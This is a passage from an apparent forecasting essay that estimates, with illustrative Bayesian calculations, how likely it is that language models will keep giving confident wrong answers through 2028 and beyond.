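Developers differ a lot in how they train models to respond when they don't know an answer. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post on arrowtsx.dev, lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for the smaller GLM-5.2. The scoring may matter too. A wrong answer loses one point on the net score, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model trained for that score would still give many wrong answers.

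Fable 5.2 could in principle pass with no new knowledge. Of every 100 questions, it now gets 79 right and 12 wrong. It would have to decline at least 11 of the 12 and no more than nine of the 79. To do that, it would need to predict its own errors well, and the way models express doubt isn't a good enough guide. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, so withholding every hedged answer would leave most of the errors. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without one. But those models had not been asked how sure they were. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that errors can be predicted in part from a model's internal activity and from whether its answer stays the same when the question is rephrased.

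Some widely reported totals are weak evidence about the trend. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Voss cites a tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. These totals show real harm, but they rise when more people use AI, including old models, even if new models invent less. The newest models rarely invent references, and *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes the rate for leading models as at or near zero.

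### Two records

That last result comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which also provides the best available reference class. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

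The refutation rate is 78% if weakened findings count as refuted and 44% if they don't. Turner writes that most of the claims are no longer true after a few months, which fits only the 78% figure. The 44% figure is better for a claim with a threshold, since a flaw that has shrunk may still exceed the threshold. Gubailovsky (2026), reporting on the study for the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, adds that about 60% of the flaws were still visible two years after publication. The dated claim has 25 months to run, so this class gives it about a 60% chance of holding.

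Three of the 50 findings were about models making things up. The finding that 55% of the references ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews in 2023 were fake has expired. The findings that models invent names for software packages and facts in niche fields have only weakened.

The second class is Marcus's six kinds of failure, none of which, by his own count, models had overcome in roughly two and a half years. Laplace's rule gave another such kind a 1/8 chance of being overcome, and so an 87.5% chance of persisting. This record is much weaker, since it rests on one critic's verdicts about one series of models. But the claim about invented facts resembles Marcus's six in an important way, because it describes a kind of error rather than a particular one and has already lasted for years. In August 2023, Fortune (2023) reported doubts that anyone could fix the problem.

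### The calculation

Every likelihood ratio below is illustrative, and so are the weights. For the dated claim:

1. Average the two classes with equal weights. (0.60 + 0.875)/2 = 73.75%, which is odds of 2.81 to 1 that the claim holds.
2. Multiply by 1.1 for the proofs, because none of them covers a system that may decline and needs only 70% right. A ratio of 1.1 is what the formula for flawed arguments gives if there is about a 7% chance that someone could extend a proof to this standard. The odds become 3.09.
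3. Multiply by 1.11 for today's failure. No model would pass today if the claim is true, and there is a 90% chance that none would pass yet if it is false (1/0.9 = 1.11). The odds become 3.43.
4. Multiply by 0.33 for the trend. Suppose that progress as fast as this year's had a 60% chance if some system is going to pass by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance if none is (0.2/0.6 = 0.33). The odds become 1.14.
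5. Convert back to a probability. 1.14/2.14 = 53%.

The tests provide two pieces of evidence, a failure that slightly supports the claim and a trend that counts strongly against it. Their combined ratio is 0.37. Someone who used only the failure would put the claim's probability at 77%.

The present claim's starting probability is at least 73.75%, because the dated claim implies it. The proofs add nothing about one particular month, but the test scores are strong evidence. If some system already met the standard, the published results would probably show it. This estimate allows a 10% chance that they wouldn't, perhaps because someone has built a system that makes Fable 5.2 decline more often and hasn't published the score. That makes the ratio 10, the odds 28 to 1, and the probability 97%.

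The probability of the never claim is the chance that the dated claim holds multiplied by the chance that a claim still standing at the end of 2028 will stand forever. The record doesn't include the second figure, but it suggests a ceiling of 39%, since 11 of the 28 findings that had not expired in Queen and Zou's study persisted or grew stronger. Most of those 11 concerned preferences and judgement rather than a lack of ability, so 20% seems more reasonable. The result is 0.53 × 0.2, or about 11%.

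### A sceptic and an optimist

A sceptic would say that wrong answers fell from 24% to 12% because models learned more facts, and that this can't continue down to 1%. The remaining questions are about the rarest facts, where the training text helps least. To decline to answer them, a model has to recognise which facts it hasn't learned, and *Wrong with Confidence* gives little reason to expect that. On this view, the progress of 2026 was nearly as likely if the standard can't be met (50%) as if it can (60%).

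An optimist would answer that Google has got wrong answers down to about 2% and Anthropic has got right answers up to 79%, so a developer only has to combine the two. Few benchmarks have rewarded declining to answer until now, so developers have had little reason to try. The optimist puts the chance of seeing this year's progress at 70% if someone is going to pass by 2028, and at 10% otherwise.

| | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist |
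|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (published flaws : kinds of failure) | 1 : 3 | 1 : 1 | 3 : 1 |
| Starting probability | 81% | 74% | 67% |
| Ratio for the proofs | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Ratio for today's failure | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Ratio for the trend | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Chance that a claim standing in 2028 stands forever | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| **Present claim** | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| **Dated claim** | 89% | 53% | 24% |
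| **Never claim** | 44% | 11% | 1% |

The sceptic and the optimist hardly disagree about the present claim. To see which input matters most for the dated claim, we can start with the middle column and replace one input at a time with the sceptic's value, then the optimist's. Their weights give 63% and 45%, their ratios for the proofs give 68% and 51%, and their ratios for the trend give 74% and 33%. The trend makes the largest difference, 41 points, so they should argue less about theorems and more about whether the last few per cent of errors are harder to remove than the earlier ones. For the never claim, the most important input is the chance of standing forever, which moves the middle figure from 11% to 27% with the sceptic's value or 3% with the optimist's.

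The threshold matters more than any of these inputs. If the threshold were 45% right and 2.5% wrong, Gemini 4 Carbon would already meet it, and all three claims would be false. If a critic and a developer each quote a probability without stating a threshold, they may not disagree, because they may have different thresholds in mind.

### Counting one cause twice

The calculation gave the proofs and today's failure separate ratios, which is safe only because both were close to 1. With larger ratios, it could give a badly wrong answer. Kalai and Vempala's result implies that base models will invent rare facts. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who wrote various academic papers and found that they invented authors less often when a paper had more citations, as expected if rarity causes the errors. In Queen and Zou's study, niche-domain errors have also outlasted fake references. These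 results all support the same explanation, so they are not three independent reasons to think the errors are permanent.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, gives the argument about rare facts a ratio of 3, and then gives a ratio of 2 to each of four tests on which models invented rare facts. The odds are then 3 × 2⁴ = 48 to 1, or 98%. But anyone who accepts the argument already expects current models to fail all four tests, whether or not a later model will succeed, so after counting the argument, the forecaster might give each failure a ratio of only 1.1. That makes the odds 3 × 1.1⁴ = 4.4 to 1, or 81%.

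The theorems also overlap. *Hallucination is Inevitable*, *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* and the first theorem in the 2025 survey all use the diagonal argument, so they should share one ratio. Mohsin and colleagues list five limitations of language models, including hallucination, and trace them to three causes: problems that no program can solve, too little data, and limited capacity. If they are right, a forecaster who has already accounted for those causes shouldn't add four more ratios for models' difficulties with long texts, reasoning, retrieval and images.

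Optimists can make the same mistake. Fake references disappeared, which helped lower the starting figure from Queen and Zou's study, and some of the progress behind that change also appears in the AA-Omniscience trend. That overlap is harmless, because leaving out the three findings about invention only moves the share that expired from 44% to 45% (21 of 47). The larger risk is that a general improvement in models during 2026 both made many of the 50 findings expire and produced the trend, so a careful optimist would move the ratio for the trend somewhat closer to 1.

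### What the next generation would change

A single system would refute the dated claim if, by 31 December 2028 and without web search, it answered at least 70% of 5,000 new private questions correctly and at most 1% incorrectly. The system would have to be finished before anyone wrote the questions. An independent tester should score it and check every answer marked wrong, because even a perfect system would fail if more than 1% of the official answers were mistaken. The sampling error at 1% is about 0.14 percentage points, so the tester should use a second set of questions if the system gets between 0.7% and 1.3% wrong.

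The tester should also ask each question several times, because a system that is right once may be wrong on the next attempt. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports a top score of 92.4% on Google DeepMind's new test of whether models get easy questions right every time.

Suppose the leading companies' next models arrive in 2027. If the dated claim is false, some later system will pass, and there might be a 30% chance that one of these already does. The way they fail also matters, so it helps to separate a near miss from a stall:

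| Result for the next generation | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New probability of the dated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the standard | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Misses, but at least 70% right and at most 6% wrong | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Misses by more than that | 65% | 20% | 79% |

A forecaster who hears only that the new models failed should raise the probability from 53% to 62%. If the failure came with another halving of Fable's wrong answers, the probability should instead fall to 44%. The probability of the never claim rises only from 11% to about 12% after a plain failure, if the chance of standing forever stays at 20%.

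A forecaster can also check the arithmetic by averaging the new probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result. This average should equal the starting probability, so a forecaster who expects to become more confident whatever happens has made a mistake. On the middle inputs, the three results have chances of 14%, 42% and 44%, and the weighted average is 53%.

If the test was sound, a pass refutes both the dated claim and the never claim. If a leaked question set or a scoring error would produce a false pass 1% of the time, the dated claim still has a probability of about 4% until someone repeats the test. With the same false-pass rate, the sceptic would drop from 89% to about 20%, and the optimist from 24% to about 1%. A plain failure would move them much less, raising the sceptic to 92% and the optimist to 31%.
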